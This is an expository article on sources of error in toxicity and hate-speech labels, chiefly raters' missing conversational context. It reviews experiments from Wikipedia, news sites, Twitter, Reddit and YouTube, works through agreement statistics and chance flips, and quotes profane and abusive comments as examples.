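# Missing context, expertise and time as causes of error in content moderation labels

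## How comments are labelled and what counts as a labelling error

Content moderation labels are people's judgements about whether an online comment is toxic, hateful or acceptable. Platforms and researchers collect large numbers of these labels, using some to train software that screens comments automatically and others to measure how well it works. The people who assign the labels, called raters, may be crowd workers, experts or professional moderators. They often see a single comment without the surrounding conversation, so even a careful rater can assign a label that he or she would change after reading the rest.

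*Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a comment that reads "Keep the hell out". A moderator who sees only that comment will probably label it toxic. The previous comment was "What was the title of that 'hell out' movie?", so the reply is an ordinary answer.

In the example, the target comment is the one the rater has to label ("Keep the hell out"), and the parent comment is the one it replies to (the question about the film). Conversational context means the parent comment, other earlier comments, the thread title and similar information that the rater sees along with the target. A label is in-context if the rater sees that context and out-of-context otherwise.

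### From thread to dataset

A labelling project begins with a choice of comments, which is rarely random. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, surveyed 135 hate speech datasets in 36 languages and found that the makers of 73 had searched for keywords or hashtags. Others collected posts from particular pages (26 datasets) or users (25), and 47 combined several methods. Searching saves money because most comments are harmless and a random sample would contain few toxic ones. But a keyword search favours comments with offensive words and probably misses those that are insulting only as a reply to something.

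Raters then follow written instructions, which can be very short. For Civil Comments, a collection of nearly two million comments from a commenting platform that closed in 2017, the instruction was "Rate the toxicity of the comment". Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), who released the collection, define toxicity in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* as anything rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that would make someone want to leave a conversation. Wang and colleagues found no reported definition of hate speech for 23 of their 135 datasets.

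Several raters then label each comment. Crowdsourced hate speech data usually has three raters per comment, according to *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2025), and a majority vote often settles the final label. Civil Comments had ten raters per comment, and Xenos and colleagues used five when they had 10,000 of the same comments labelled again with the parent comment in view. The ratings can be averaged instead, so if seven out of ten raters call a comment toxic, it gets a score of 0.7 rather than the label "toxic". In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) point out that a majority vote can give opposite labels to two comments containing the same phrase merely because different raters judged them.

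Adding raters reduces some mistakes. If each rater independently has a 20 per cent chance of mislabelling a comment, a majority of three is wrong 10.4 per cent of the time and a majority of five 5.8 per cent. But raters' errors are not independent when they all lack the same thing. If the question about the film is missing from one rater's screen, it is missing from all ten, so adding more raters would not help.

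Developers use the finished labels to train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled comments to label new ones. They normally hold some comments back as a test set and score the classifier by how often it matches the human labels, so the same kind of labelling mistake can affect both training and scoring. Borkan and colleagues, who used Civil Comments to test two public toxicity classifiers, acknowledge that their measures assume reliable labels and that this assumption does not always hold. In newer projects, AI systems do part of the labelling. In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had the language model GPT-4o label 125,000 training comments from Reddit threads in six languages. Three human raters per comment, who could see the thread, labelled a test set of just under 3,000.

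### What agreement statistics measure

The usual check on quality is whether raters agree. The simplest figure is raw agreement, the share of comments to which two raters give the same label. It is hard to interpret because two people who label at random also agree some of the time, and they agree very often when one label is much commoner than the other. Agreement statistics correct for this. The best known is Cohen's kappa:

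κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when raters agree no more than chance would produce. In Civil Comments about 8 per cent of comments carry a toxic label, by the count in *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023). Take 1,000 comments and two imaginary raters who each call 8 per cent of them toxic:

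| | Rater B: toxic | Rater B: not toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: toxic | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Rater A: not toxic | 50 | 870 | 920 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

The two raters agree on 900 of the 1,000 comments, so raw agreement is 90 per cent. By chance, both would say "toxic" 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064 of the time and "not toxic" 0.92 × 0.92 = 0.8464 of the time, which makes chance agreement 0.853. Kappa is (0.900 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853), or about 0.32. It is this low because rater B agrees on only 30 of the 80 comments that rater A calls toxic, as the table shows. If each rater had called half the comments toxic, the same 90 per cent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

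The effect grows as the category gets rarer. Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, describes a task in which about 1 per cent of the items are positive. Two raters could mark completely different items as positive and still agree on 98 per cent of the data. Artstein also notes that computational linguists generally accept agreement coefficients above 0.8 as reliable, and sometimes accept lower ones. Krippendorff's alpha, the other statistic in common use, is calculated from disagreement instead of agreement and can give some disagreements more weight than others, which suits labels on a scale.

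A supplier's choice of agreement statistic affects how reliable its labels look. Xenos and colleagues report 92 per cent raw agreement and a kappa of 0.84 for their in-context labels. They use free-marginal kappa, which fixes chance agreement at one half when there are two categories, however rare toxic comments are. If 8 per cent of the raters' labels were "toxic", Cohen's kappa would be about 0.46 for the same raw agreement. Both calculations are valid, but the 0.84 is not comparable with another project's Cohen's kappa.

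Labels can also be wrong when any of these statistics is high. Artstein and Poesio (2008) remark in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that two observers can share a prejudice and both be mistaken. Missing context can also lead raters to agree on a wrong label. Ten raters who see "Keep the hell out" by itself may well be unanimous, which would raise the agreement statistic even if their label is wrong in context.

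### Applying a rule and reporting a view

Whether a label is wrong depends on the rater's task. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish prescriptive tasks, in which raters apply somebody else's rule, from descriptive tasks, in which raters report their own view. A platform that wants to enforce its content policy needs a prescriptive task, while a researcher who wants to know what different people find hateful needs a descriptive one.

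In one experiment, 60 raters in three groups of 20 labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second group used detailed guidelines to judge whether each tweet met the criteria for hate speech. The third group answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition.

| Group | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa (a version for more than two raters) |
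|---|---|---|
| Own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Rule with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Rule with short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The third row matters most for anyone commissioning labels. Those raters were supposed to apply a rule, yet they agreed no better than people giving their personal opinion, and there was no systematic difference between the two groups in which tweets split their raters. Evidently, raters given only a sentence or two of definition fall back on their own views. Even long guidelines have gaps. Röttger and colleagues think many existing datasets fall undesirably between a survey of opinion and a consistent application of one rule.

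In a rule-applying task, a label is an error if the rater got the rule or the comment wrong. In an opinion-recording task, nobody else can overrule a rater's view, but the rater can still misreport it. For example, a rater who objects to abuse but not to film titles might call "Keep the hell out" toxic because the question it answered was missing. That label would not match the rater's own standard. Röttger and colleagues therefore say that disagreement in an opinion task may come from differing beliefs or from rater error, and that agreement statistics cannot be used to tell which.

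Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, build the same separation into a statistical model of labelling, in which each rater may have a personal true label for a comment and may still fail to report it. In one of their examples, two raters who both find sarcasm offensive label the remark "Whatever you say, boss." One notices the sarcasm and marks the remark offensive, while the other, who regularly misses such cues, marks it inoffensive. They appear to disagree about what is offensive, but their labels differ only because one of them missed the sarcasm.

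*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) provides direct evidence that people sometimes no longer stand by labels they gave in good faith. Four raters judged whether the second sentence in each of 500 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and gave a one-sentence reason for each label. A month or more later, they saw everyone's labels and reasons without names, including their own, and judged whether each made sense. They did not uphold 221 of their own 1,933 labels, about 11 per cent. This figure should not be applied to toxicity labels, because judging logical relations is not content moderation and the raters could learn from other people's reasons as well as take a fresh look.

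In a similar exercise on toxic comments, Schouten and colleagues had raters review their answers on 47 English comments, with the other raters' choices in view, and correct the mistakes they found. The exercise included only comments whose toxicity the raters already agreed on, so the questions were about what a comment implied and about whom. Error was the main explanation for disagreement in between 2 and 21 per cent of the comments, depending on the question. The exercise shows that raters can recognise their own mistakes in this kind of material, but it does not measure the error rate for the yes-or-no toxicity label.

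### The informed label

A rater's informed label for a comment is the label they would give under the same instructions if they had the relevant context, knowledge and time. Two raters can have different informed labels for the same comment. The instructions must stay the same because rewriting the guidelines changes the question the rater is answering.

Write L for the label a rater actually gave and L* for the same rater's informed label. Two definitions follow.

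- **Reducible error:** L differs from L*, and the difference disappears when the rater gets the missing context, knowledge or time.
- **Difference of opinion:** the L* of one rater differs from the L* of another, although both are equally well informed and have had time to think.

Observed agreement is a poor guide to whether raters have made errors or whether their informed labels would differ. Two raters can disagree although their informed labels are the same, as with the sarcastic remark to the boss, or agree when both are in error, as with the film title seen alone. They can also agree only because they lack the context. For example, both call "Keep the hell out" toxic at first, but after seeing the question, one withdraws the label and the other still objects to the language, so the added context removes an error but lowers agreement.

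Nobody can observe an informed label directly, so a commissioner supplies the missing context, expertise or time and looks for a flip, which is a change in the comment's final yes-or-no label with and without the addition. A flip is a reason to suspect an error but doesn't prove one, since extra material can also mislead or distract a rater. Someone also has to decide which context is relevant. One parent comment is enough for the film example, but an in-joke may need the whole thread.

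### Missing inputs and other causes

Definitions of labelling error in the research literature tend to leave out attentive raters who lack context. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) lists sloppiness, misunderstood instructions and technical faults in the interface as examples of error, and distinguishes these from variation caused by real ambiguity and subjectivity, which nobody can or should eliminate. The rater who saw only "Keep the hell out" was attentive, understood the instructions and had a working screen, but would still change the label after seeing one more line, so neither category fits. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) comes closer, with separate categories for imprecise task definitions, texts that need more context, and the rater's background and state of mind.

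It is useful to separate the causes because their remedies differ. Most of the examples below are tweets collected by Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023) in *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, and the last is from Chew and colleagues.

| Cause | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Missing conversation | A rater sees "Wtaf, a farce in three parts:" without the parts | Showing the thread |
| Missing subject knowledge | A rater misreads a tweet in an unfamiliar variety of English about how shops treat Black customers | A rater who knows the variety |
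| Missing time | A headline quotes a taunt to protesters, "You Ain't Got No Guns", and a hurried rater takes it for the poster's own words | A slower reading |
| Careless work | A rater marks "In a singular voice, art across the world.." as offensive | Screening raters |
| Unclear instructions | "2nd wave about to be a bitch", under guidelines silent on swearing at nobody in particular | A clearer rule |
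| Difference of opinion | "You're being ridiculous" offends one rater every time and another never | Nothing; record both views |

Real cases do not always fit in one row. Sandri and colleagues themselves class the headline as ambiguity and the swearing as subjectivity, and only a test with more time or a better rule would show whether those remedies work. To label a reclaimed slur, one that members of a group use among themselves, a rater may need to know both the community and who wrote the comment. Lack of time and carelessness produce labels that look identical, but a hurried rater would do better with more time, while a careless one had enough time and did not use it. Repeat labelling, in which the same rater labels the same comment again later, helps to separate unstable labels from settled views, as *Consistency is Key* (2023) argues.

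It is hard to say how common each cause is. Sandri and colleagues examined 2,574 tweets on which five crowd workers had disagreed about offensiveness. They attributed 1,699 of the disagreements, about two thirds, to subjectivity, 503 to ambiguity, 360 to missing information and only 12 to sloppy work. The low count for sloppy work probably reflects the strict quality control behind the original dataset. The count for subjectivity is less secure because it rests mainly on one trained linguist's reading of the tweets, and a second linguist who classified 200 of them reached a kappa of 0.59 with the first. About 40 per cent of the tweets had more than one plausible cause, but the totals include only the first one listed. Missing information was the cause that most often accompanied subjectivity, yet nobody gave the original raters the missing information to see whether they would change their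 minds. The study also included only tweets on which raters had disagreed, so it could not detect comments that all five had misread in the same way.

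## Showing raters the conversation

Researchers measure how often a missing conversation changes a label by having people label comments both alone and with the earlier messages in view. At least five such experiments appeared between 2020 and 2022, using comments from Wikipedia, news sites, Twitter, Reddit and YouTube. In two of them, about 5 per cent of yes-or-no labels flipped when raters could see the parent comment, and the figure was higher in samples with more swearing or hostility. Seeing the context made raters harsher in some experiments and more lenient in others.

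### What happened to the labels

In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) took 250 random comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. One group of crowd workers saw each comment alone, and a separate group also saw the parent comment and the title of the discussion. Three people in each group rated every comment, and the researchers rounded the average to a yes-or-no label. The group without context labelled 11 comments toxic, and the group with context labelled 16. Thirteen labels (5.2 per cent) differed between the groups, nine of them toxic only with context and four toxic only without it. The researchers report the increase as statistically significant, but 13 differing labels are weak evidence of a direction, because a fair coin tossed 13 times gives a split at least as uneven as nine to four about 27 per cent of the time.

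They also had raters label 10,000 comments alone and a different 10,000 with context. The raters marked 59 comments (0.6 per cent) as toxic without context and 151 (1.5 per cent) with it. Chance in drawing the comments is unlikely to explain this gap, though differences between the raters might. Because the two sets contained different comments, we can't tell how many labels would have changed with context.

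Xenos and colleagues relabelled part of Civil Comments, a set of comments from news sites, to compare labels for the same comments with and without conversational context. Ten raters had labelled each comment without context, and five labelled it with context. With context, the share of raters calling a comment toxic fell for 24.3 per cent of the comments and rose for 9.6 per cent. When these shares were rounded to yes or no, 94.7 per cent of the labels stayed the same.

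The 24.3 and 9.6 per cent do not isolate the effect of context, because the number of raters changed as well. Suppose context makes no difference to a set of mild comments, and every rater has a 5 per cent chance of calling each one toxic. Ten raters would still produce a higher score than five for 31 per cent of the comments and a lower score for 21 per cent, because a group of ten is more likely to include someone who objects. Xenos and colleagues also found fewer comments scoring above 0.2 when raters saw the parent, which suggests that context caused some of the fall in scores. But the old and new ratings came from separate projects, and more lenient raters in the new one could account for part of the fall.

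Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021), in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, kept the raters more constant. Crowd workers labelled 8,018 tweets with all the earlier tweets in the thread that the researchers could retrieve. About three months later, workers from the same pool labelled the tweets alone. Three people judged each tweet both times, and the majority decided its label. Raters labelled 1,472 tweets (18 per cent) abusive when they saw them alone, but only 800 (10 per cent) when they saw the context. Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia (2021), in *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations*, counted 1,070 tweets in these data whose label changed with context, 81 per cent of them from abusive to not abusive.

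This sample may lean towards harmless swearing. Menini and colleagues started from an older collection, and by 2019 they could download only 38 per cent of its abusive tweets, compared with 55 per cent of the others. They suggest that users had deleted some tweets and that Twitter had suspended some accounts. If the worst tweets were the most likely to disappear, a larger share of the remaining tweets would be ones that only looked abusive.

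Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022), in *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, asked raters to label Reddit comments as hate, neutral or counter-hate, which means challenging or condemning someone else's hate. They searched for comments containing words from lists of hate terms, then paired those comments with their parents and with their replies. This produced 6,846 pairs, each consisting of a parent comment and a reply to it, the target. One group of 375 people labelled the targets with the parent in view, and another 299 people labelled them without it. The two sets of labels differed for 38.3 per cent of comments, although the abstract says that judgements change for "most comments". Some labels would have differed even if both groups had seen the parent, because different people were judging.

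Among the comments that raters labelled hate in context, 34.2 per cent had looked neutral alone and 8.4 per cent had looked like counter-hate. Yu and colleagues misread these figures from their own table, writing that many comments perceived as hate become neutral once raters see the parent. Counter-hate was even harder to recognise without the parent. Raters who saw only the target comment identified 26.2 per cent of it, called 55.1 per cent neutral and took 18.7 per cent for hate. Fewer labels would change if the only choice were hate or not hate. Based on these percentages and the overall share of each label, seeing the parent would change roughly 21 per cent of those labels, 12 per cent to hate and 9 per cent to not hate.

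*Quantifying the impact of context on the quality of manual hate speech annotation* (Ljubešić, Mozetič and Kralj Novak, 2022) reports the most carefully controlled comparison. Ten experienced raters, all master's students, labelled 10,759 comments on YouTube videos about COVID-19 as acceptable, inappropriate, offensive or violent. They first labelled the comments in whole discussion threads, then two weeks later in isolation and in random order. Two students judged each comment in each round, and the researchers redistributed the comments between rounds so that nobody judged the same one twice.

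When raters could see the thread, the share of labels in the three unacceptable categories was 2.5 percentage points higher. Agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was about 0.035 higher, and the improvement was clearer for replies than for comments that started a thread. The violent category changed most in relative terms. In 62 pairs of labels, the comment was labelled violent with context and acceptable without it, compared with 23 pairs where the labels were reversed. Ljubešić and colleagues treat the higher agreement as an imperfect sign of better labels.

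Researchers can also ask raters whether they needed the context. In *Introducing CAD* (Vidgen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021), trained raters read whole Reddit threads and labelled about 25,000 posts and comments. For each abusive entry, they noted whether their label depended on earlier messages. About 25 to 32 per cent of these labels did, depending on the type of abuse, and *Graphically Speaking* (2025) gives an overall figure of one third. These figures are based on the raters' own reports, since nobody labelled the same entries without the thread.

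The third is a share of abusive labels, whereas the 5 per cent in the Wikipedia and news-site experiments is a share of all comments. Abuse made up about 19 per cent of the labels that Vidgen and colleagues collected, so the abuse that raters could recognise only in context was about 5 or 6 per cent of all labels. A flip rate of 5 per cent across all comments can also affect a large share of the toxic ones. In the Wikipedia experiment, nine of the 16 comments that were toxic in context had looked acceptable alone. In the Twitter data, the same was true of about 200 of the 800 abusive tweets. Anyone commissioning labels to catch abuse should therefore ask for the flip rate among toxic comments as well as the overall rate.

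### Why the direction differs

The papers don't reliably report the direction of one another's results. Xenos and colleagues found a fall in toxicity and call it consistent with the 2020 Wikipedia work, writing that raters in that study who saw the parent post perceived fewer posts as toxic. But the 2020 paper, which shares several authors with theirs, reports a rise in both of its experiments. Ljubešić and colleagues make the opposite mistake, citing the news-site experiment, which found a fall, as showing a rise.

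Much of the real difference may come from how many comments look toxic to begin with. A comment can lose a toxic label only if raters gave it one when they saw it alone. If *t* is the share of comments labelled toxic alone, then:

change in toxic share = (1 − *t*) × (share of non-toxic comments that gain the label) − *t* × (share of toxic comments that lose it)

Three of the experiments provide enough figures to calculate each part. The numbers for Yu and colleagues are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

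| Experiment | Toxic, abusive or hateful when seen alone | Of these, lost the label in context | Of the rest, gained the label in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues (250 comments) | 4.4% | 36% | 3.8% |
| Menini and colleagues | 18.4% | 59% | 3.0% |
| Yu and colleagues (hate or not) | 25% | 36% | 16% |

Context may have raised the toxic share on Wikipedia and lowered it on Twitter because only 4.4 per cent of the Wikipedia comments looked toxic alone, compared with 18.4 per cent of the tweets. On both sites, only 3 or 4 per cent of the comments that looked harmless alone gained a toxic label when raters saw the context. The Twitter raters withdrew a larger share of their toxic labels, but they also had proportionally more to withdraw. If 18.4 per cent of the Wikipedia comments had looked toxic alone, and raters had added and withdrawn labels at the same rates, context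 would have lowered the toxic share by 3.6 percentage points instead of raising it by 2. If only 4.4 per cent of the tweets had looked abusive alone, context would have raised the abusive share very slightly. The explanation is only plausible, because the Wikipedia rates rest on 13 changed labels.

The share of Reddit comments labelled hateful rose from a quarter without context to 28 per cent with it. The starting rate does not explain this rise, because it left plenty of labels to withdraw. Hostile context is the likely reason. Yu and colleagues deliberately included replies to comments containing hate words, so many of the comments being rated answered something hateful. The same pattern appears in the Twitter data. According to Anuchitanukul and colleagues, tweets that became abusive in context most often followed something negative, while tweets that became acceptable mostly followed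 something neutral. Hostile context may also help to explain the rise on YouTube, where about a quarter of labels were unacceptable even without context. Ljubešić and colleagues describe one of the threads as very loaded and aggressive.

Context can also lead raters to remove toxic labels from posts that contain swearing. Menini and colleagues measured the correlation between abusive labels and profanity, where 0 means the two are unrelated and 1 means they always occur together. It was 0.77 when raters saw the tweet alone and 0.39 when they saw the thread. Raters seem to treat a swear word as strong evidence of abuse when they see only the tweet, and to rely on it much less when they can read the exchange. A sample with a lot of casual swearing therefore contains many toxic labels that could change if raters saw the thread.

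The amount of context explains less. Raters who saw only the parent and perhaps a title were harsher on Wikipedia and more lenient on news sites, while raters who saw whole threads were more lenient on Twitter and harsher on YouTube. Within the Twitter data, however, there is a pattern:

| Earlier tweets shown | Abusive when seen alone | Abusive in context | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 12% | 42% |
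| 2 to 5 | 18% | 10% | 47% |
| 6 or more | 14% | 6% | 56% |

Menini and colleagues conclude that raters find fewer tweets abusive when the context is longer. This is only partly right, because even raters who saw no context found tweets from long threads less abusive. Showing the context did reduce abusive labels by a larger proportion in longer threads, but those threads contained different tweets. No one compared labels for the same tweet between raters who saw one earlier tweet and raters who saw six.

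### How earlier messages change the meaning of a comment

**Friendly profanity.** One of the tweets reads "hell yeah bitches hate that shit", which looks like an insult to women. It was a reply to someone joking about giving up the word "bitch", and Menini and colleagues infer that the two were probably friends. In another exchange, a user announced an angry phone call about an unanswered email, and the reply "I'm fucking hanging up now" was a joke in the voice of the person being called. Context can show raters that nobody in the conversation was under attack, but they still need guidelines that specify whether the platform allows "bitches" between friends.

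**Sarcasm.** Context can make a sarcastic comment look more hostile or less. "Great argument!" is praise when it stands alone, but on Wikipedia it answered someone who had just called another editor "inherently stupid". The tweet "Yeah. Those damn victims...they're the worst!" sounds callous, but it was mocking a Penn State trustee. The tweet before it reported the trustee's remark about his sympathy for the victims of Jerry Sandusky, a football coach convicted of child sexual abuse. A rater who has never heard of Sandusky could still miss the point after reading both tweets.

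People often repeat an insult to object to it. One news-site commenter replied to a comment ending with "sorry for your ignorance" by writing "I'd think about finding out some facts before calling someone else ignorant, Rex." Of the raters who saw only the reply, 80 per cent called it toxic, compared with 20 per cent of those who also saw the parent comment.

Raters who saw "You're a sick person" alone labelled it hate, while raters who also saw the comment it replied to, "Go watch your incest porn on your own time", labelled it counter-hate. Whether the label should change depends on the instructions. Yu and colleagues had a separate category for people who push back, but under a rule against rude comments, the reply is still rude, whoever started it. If the guidelines don't cover provocation, each rater has to decide how much it excuses, and showing the parent comment could then produce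 new disagreement.

Replies that agree with a hateful comment often contain no offensive word, so raters who see them alone have no reason to object. "A brick is more effective" looked neutral to raters who saw nothing else. The comment it answered said that a woman "needs a high-five in the face with a chair". Vidgen and colleagues give an invented example in which one person wants to shoot members of some group and another answers "Go do it!"

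**Unclear reference.** A comment can also be abusive because of whom or what it refers to. Vidgen and colleagues name pronouns such as "they" as one of the two main reasons their raters needed earlier messages. "Found the short guy!" seems harmless alone, but it is a jibe at short men when read as a reply to a man of average height who dismisses a complaint about seating. Two raters who saw only the YouTube comment "Good time to disinfect the room with a bomb" thought it acceptable. Both raters who had the context called it violent, because the video showed the US president meeting members of Congress.

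Some changes are harder to explain. One news-site commenter made a jibe about Justin Trudeau apologising for his father and himself ruining the Canadian economy. Another asked what that had to do with the abuse of children in residential schools. The share of raters who called the question toxic rose from 30 to 60 per cent when they could see the jibe, although the jibe, if anything, makes the question look more reasonable.

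### How much of the thread to show

Pavlopoulos, Xenos and Yu and their colleagues all showed raters only one earlier message, the parent. Reading more takes longer, and Yu and colleagues also worried that a full conversation might sway raters' own opinions. The parent is enough for most of the examples above, but Vidgen and colleagues report that raters needed several earlier messages in some cases. Anuchitanukul and colleagues point out that a new post on Twitter may refer to any previous post in the thread, so the one directly before it can be irrelevant. Ljubešić and colleagues found that most of the most extreme label changes on YouTube, between acceptable and violent, depended on the topic of the video and the discussion as a whole, not on the neighbouring replies.

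The amount of extra reading depends on how a project selects its comments. Parent comments in the news-site data averaged 69 words and target comments 57, so adding the parent more than doubled the reading for each label. If raters label every comment in a thread in order, they read each one once, and the context adds almost no reading. Ljubešić and colleagues used this method and report comparable costs with and without context. They conclude that nobody should label hate speech outside its conversation. Following that advice takes more work when the comments come from thousands of unrelated threads.

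When raters label whole threads, one mistake can produce several wrong labels. Vidgen and colleagues noticed that a rater who misses abuse early in a thread also misses the later comments that depend on it.

For comments from scattered threads, a sensible default is to show the parent comment and the title of the discussion, article or video, and to let raters open earlier messages if they need more. The title adds only a few words and would have helped with some of the YouTube examples. If a project needs many comments from the same discussions, it is better to show whole threads in their original order. In either case, the commissioner should record what each rater saw. Menini and colleagues warn that deleted tweets left gaps in their threads, and a label isn't fully in-context if part of the conversation was missing.

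### Getting raters to read it

In preliminary trials, Pavlopoulos and colleagues showed crowd workers more of the preceding comments and found that they tended to ignore the context completely. The researchers went back to showing only the parent comment and the title, and added a question that raters could not answer without reading the parent: "Was the parent comment less, more, or equally toxic?" But the question may also have made raters more alert to toxicity, and only the group with context had a parent to compare, so the question could explain some of the rise in toxic labels on Wikipedia.

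Yu and colleagues used the layout of the task instead. Raters saw the parent first, waited for a short delay, clicked a button to reveal the target, and waited again before they could submit a label. The delays grew with the length of the text, to a few seconds at most. The researchers also blocked anyone who submitted more than ten tasks at an average of under five seconds each, half the time the task had taken in a pilot. Delays do not hint at an answer, as a question about toxicity might, but they guarantee only that the parent was visible long enough to read.

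Test items can show whether raters read the context, but only if the right answer depends on it. Menini and colleagues put a tweet with a known answer into every group of five, a common way of catching careless work. "A brick is more effective", shown under the message it replies to, would be a good test item, because a rater who skips that message will probably call the reply harmless. An openly abusive comment would not work, since raters can label it correctly without reading anything else.

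It also helps to ask raters to mark the labels for which they needed the earlier messages, as Vidgen and colleagues did. The marks show which comments a later project could not safely label without those messages. They can also reveal raters who never report needing the context, even for comments that make no sense without it.

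## Checking whether a changed label is a corrected label

Counting every changed label as a corrected error will overstate how much context helps. In most experiments on conversational context, different people judged the comment the second time, and they might have disagreed with the first group even without seeing the conversation. The conversation can also mislead raters into giving a worse label.

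### How often labels flip by chance

Suppose each rater has a 10 per cent chance of calling a particular comment toxic, whether or not the parent comment is in view. A majority of three says "toxic" if two raters object or all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The panel therefore labels the comment toxic 2.8 per cent of the time. A second, independent panel has the same chance of doing so, and the two panels differ when one says "toxic" and the other does not:

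2 × 0.028 × 0.972 = 0.054

About 5.4 per cent of such comments would flip even if context had no effect at all. Chance flips are far more common when raters are divided:

| Chance that one rater says "toxic" | Majority of three says "toxic" | Two panels of three differ | Two panels of five differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 5.4% | 1.7% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 18.6% | 10.9% |
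| 40% | 35.2% | 45.6% | 43.3% |

Larger panels remove most chance flips for comments that few raters object to, but hardly any for contested ones.

Individual raters vary in what they call toxic. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) compared single Civil Comments raters, drawn at random, with the majority of each comment's other raters. The single rater disagreed with the majority on 6.5 per cent of the comments the majority had judged non-toxic and about 40 per cent of those it had judged toxic.

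In their small Wikipedia experiment of 2020, Pavlopoulos and colleagues found that 5.2 per cent of labels differed between panels of three raters. Chance alone would produce almost exactly that rate if 10 per cent of raters objected to each comment. Real comments vary more in how many raters object to them, but a plausible mixture gives a similar result. If each rater had a 2 per cent chance of objecting to 220 of the 250 comments and a 40 per cent chance of objecting to the other 30, about 14 labels would differ by chance, and each panel would call about 11 comments toxic. In the experiment, 13 labels differed, and one group had 11 toxic comments while the other had 16.

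This shows that chance could have caused all the flips, but not that it did. The expected number depends on how well whole panels agree with each other. If two panels each call a share *t* of comments toxic, and κ is Cohen's kappa between their final labels, then:

chance flip rate = 2 × *t* × (1 − *t*) × (1 − κ)

Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, argue that projects should report agreement between combined labels as well as agreement between individuals. Combined labels can agree much more closely: when they twice repeated a test in which people score the similarity of word pairs, single ratings had a reliability of 0.574 and averages over 13 raters had a reliability of 0.940. They know of no formula for the reliability of majority votes on yes-or-no labels, so the most direct way to measure it is to have a second panel repeat the work.

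Nobody did that for the Wikipedia comments. Chance alone would explain the 13 changed labels if kappa between panels was about 0.49. Pavlopoulos and colleagues report an alpha of about 0.7 between individual raters in their larger sample, which would suggest fewer changes by chance. But they calculated it from 123 comments, and a random 123 would include only one or two toxic comments at that sample's toxicity rates.

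The direction of the change is also uncertain, since an exact two-sided sign test on the nine-to-four split gives a p-value of about 0.27. The paper's one-sided test gave a p-value below 0.01. That test presumably used the raters' individual scores, since a one-sided comparison of 11 toxic comments in 250 with 16 in 250 gives about 0.16. Only 19 people rated with context and 23 without, so each judged some 30 to 40 comments, and one or two strict raters could have produced the difference.

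The rise in the larger Wikipedia sample still holds. Chance disagreement affects both sets of comments equally, so it cannot explain a gap of more than six standard errors.

### Panels of different sizes

Panels of different sizes can shift labels in one direction. Xenos and colleagues compared their five in-context raters with earlier raters, who they say numbered ten per comment. But Yue counted only four raters for 66 per cent of the Civil Comments posts, and one example that Xenos and colleagues print has an out-of-context score of 36.6 per cent, which ten raters cannot produce.

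The number of raters matters because Yue treats a comment as toxic if at least half its raters say so. That takes two votes out of four, a tie, but three out of five. If each rater has a 10 per cent chance of calling a comment toxic, four raters will label it toxic 5.2 per cent of the time and five raters 0.9 per cent. By Yue's count, the original raters called 7.2 per cent of the replies toxic, and the raters who saw the parent comment called 1.2 per cent toxic. The voting rule could explain much of that drop.

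A comment's score is the share of raters who object to it. Xenos and colleagues found that far more scores fell than rose. If context has no effect and every rater has a 5 per cent chance of objecting, moving from four raters to five lowers the score of about 18 per cent of comments and raises it for 19 per cent. So if most comments had four earlier raters rather than ten, panel size explains little of the imbalance, and the likely causes are context or more lenient raters.

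### When context misleads

Anuchitanukul and colleagues tried to find out why labels had changed in the Twitter data that Menini and colleagues collected. One of the authors read all 1,070 flipped tweets with their context and sorted them into four groups:

| Coder's verdict | Share of flips | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Raters needed the context | 55% | A user bites into a pastry and calls it "that hoe": toxic alone, acceptable in context |
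| The out-of-context label was wrong whatever the context | 21% | "That Trump monkey wannabe": acceptable alone, toxic in context |
| The in-context label was wrong, perhaps because the context misled raters | 10% | "He's a disgusting excuse for a human", about the US president: toxic alone, acceptable in context |
| The tweet was unclear either way and the choice arbitrary | 14% | "I'm chill u motherfucker", answering "What do u see me as": toxic alone, acceptable in context |

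By this count, 76 per cent of the flips ended with the label that the coder thought right, but only 55 per cent did so because of the context. Where the context was not the reason, a fresh panel that saw only the tweet might have made the same correction.

Only one person coded the tweets, so nobody knows whether a second coder would have divided them the same way. Two of the categories depend on which condition a label came from, so the coder had to know this and could have unintentionally favoured the in-context label. The coder's opinion also outweighed that of the three raters who had voted on each label. Raters who accepted the tweet about the president, which answered an accusation of sexual assault, may have understood it and thought the insult deserved. That would be a mistake under a rule against insults, but a legitimate answer if they were asked for their own view. The percentages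 are therefore a rough guide to one dataset. Anuchitanukul and colleagues relied on them more heavily, reversing 106 labels and dropping 155 tweets before training their classifiers.

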